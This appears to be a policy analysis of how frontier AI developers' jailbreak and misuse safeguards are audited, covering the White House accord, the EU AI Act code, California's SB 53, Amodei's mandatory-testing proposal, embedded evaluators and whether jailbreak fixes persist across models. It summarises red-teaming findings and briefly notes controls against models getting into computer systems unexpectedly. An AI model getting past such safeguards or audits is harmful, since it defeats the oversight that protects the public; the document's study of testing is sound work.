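**The White House accord** is a one-page set of promises that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text says the steps may one day become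 law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation.

The audits may not cover misuse safeguards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The controls the White House described are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a problem of models acting on their own. An auditor could approve such controls without trying a jailbreak. Each company will also choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor.

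The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets developers do this themselves. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Signatories, however, must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or the company looked for evaluators and couldn't find any. They must also make their safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

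The code describes the outside evaluations it requires in terms of a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. A developer might therefore satisfy that requirement with a capability test like SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6, which was run with the content filters off and so doesn't show whether they work.

The Commission can close that gap. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the company to restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published a test of any named model's misuse safeguards.

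California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they could comply by reporting that none were.

The law makes adequacy claims riskier in one respect. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A claim that safeguards are sufficient would be very hard to prove false, much harder than a claim that testers found no universal jailbreak when they had found one.

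### Proposals for mandatory testing

In June, Amodei made the most detailed proposal from a developer, arguing that the executive order should go further and require tests for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two days after Axios reported this, the government withdrew his company's model without any such process.

His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of development. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable.

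Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with "employee-like access". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes a good reason Amodei gave for them in September. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, Amodei wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same problem makes commissioned red-teaming hard to interpret. An embedded evaluator could see how many jailbreaks the testers found, which ones the company called minor, and whether anyone retried the attacks after the company's fixes.

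Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop. SecureBio is the most relevant of the three to biological misuse because it already tests OpenAI's biology filters.

The objections come from people who want stricter rules as well as from people who distrust Anthropic's motives:

- Access may fall short of the promise. Zvi writes that Anthropic and then OpenAI made an excellent commitment but aren't giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.
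- Companies can write reports to satisfy the letter of a law. Zvi points out that Anthropic has one framework for SB 53 and another, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it treats as the real one.
- Tests may have no consequences. The major developers already test their models and let third parties do so, and Zvi asks what would give the results any force.
- The rules would favour rich companies. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily afford government tests and embedded evaluators, while a smaller company trying to catch up would pay the same with far less money.

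METR's first project inside Anthropic somewhat supports the worry about access. METR spent about eleven weeks there and published an estimate of how fast the company's models were improving. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wasn't studying jailbreaks, so this doesn't show what Anthropic would redact from a report on them. Some redaction would be reasonable in such a report, because a full account could teach people how to attack the model.

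The cost objection is weaker for misuse safeguards than for the rest of the package. FAR.AI's random search for attacks on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700, not counting staff time. Several weeks of expert red-teaming would cost far more, but any company that can train a frontier model can easily afford a basic test that catches the weakest safeguards.

The hardest question is what consequences an assessment should have. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a release, but somebody would have to decide which results justify that. If any universal jailbreak were enough, UK AISI's record suggests that no model would pass. If the regulator instead accepted "sufficient" safeguards without defining the word, the law would have the same weakness as the companies' own frameworks.

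A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress would, according to Tech Trenches, have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the published jailbreaks would clearly have met that test, because finding a jailbreak doesn't show that anyone is about to use it.

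The draft would also have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation. After the leak, Anthropic's policy staff said they would change that part, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. He also opposes shielding companies from liability merely because they comply. His proposal is better than the draft, but it isn't a bill, and Congress hasn't enacted either proposal.

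### Whether fixes last

OpenAI has published the best evidence that jailbreak fixes carry over from one model to the next. Before releasing Astra, it reran old jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying results on ExploitBench, and systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits, which suggests that the fixes block more than the exact wording testers had reported.

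Even after repairs, OpenAI found further jailbreaks of Astra when it searched for new techniques, much as UK AISI had predicted for GPT-5.6. Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one model to the next, as it did with GPT-6.2 only two months after OpenAI had advertised Astra's improvement.

FAR.AI got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 but found no universal jailbreak in either company's flagship model a year later. These results come closest to outside evidence that improvements last. However, the later models were new and had largely new safeguards, so the results are better evidence of the two companies' investment than of whether any single fix lasted.

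For most findings, no outside group has published a retest. UK AISI couldn't verify the final fix for GPT-5.5, and no outside group has published a retest of the GPT-5.6 repairs on the later models that rely on them. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received only an automated reply, and the loophole LayerX reported in Claude was still open weeks later.

Developers could ask whoever found a weakness to try the same attack on the launch version and on the next model, and publish the result in one line. The retest would often take little work, because the tester already has the attack.

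### Promises that developers dropped

Some safeguards became stronger, but Anthropic loosened its commitments about them. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels of risk and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025 without having fully defined level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had included detailed early-warning tests, and that these were still missing.

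The February 2026 change mattered more because it removed Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned critique, says a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders deciding that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is "material". No outside test led to either change.

Nine months later, Anthropic paused general release even though its competitors hadn't agreed to do the same. The pause was in the spirit of the promise Anthropic had deleted, but the company can end it whenever it decides that its classifiers are good enough.
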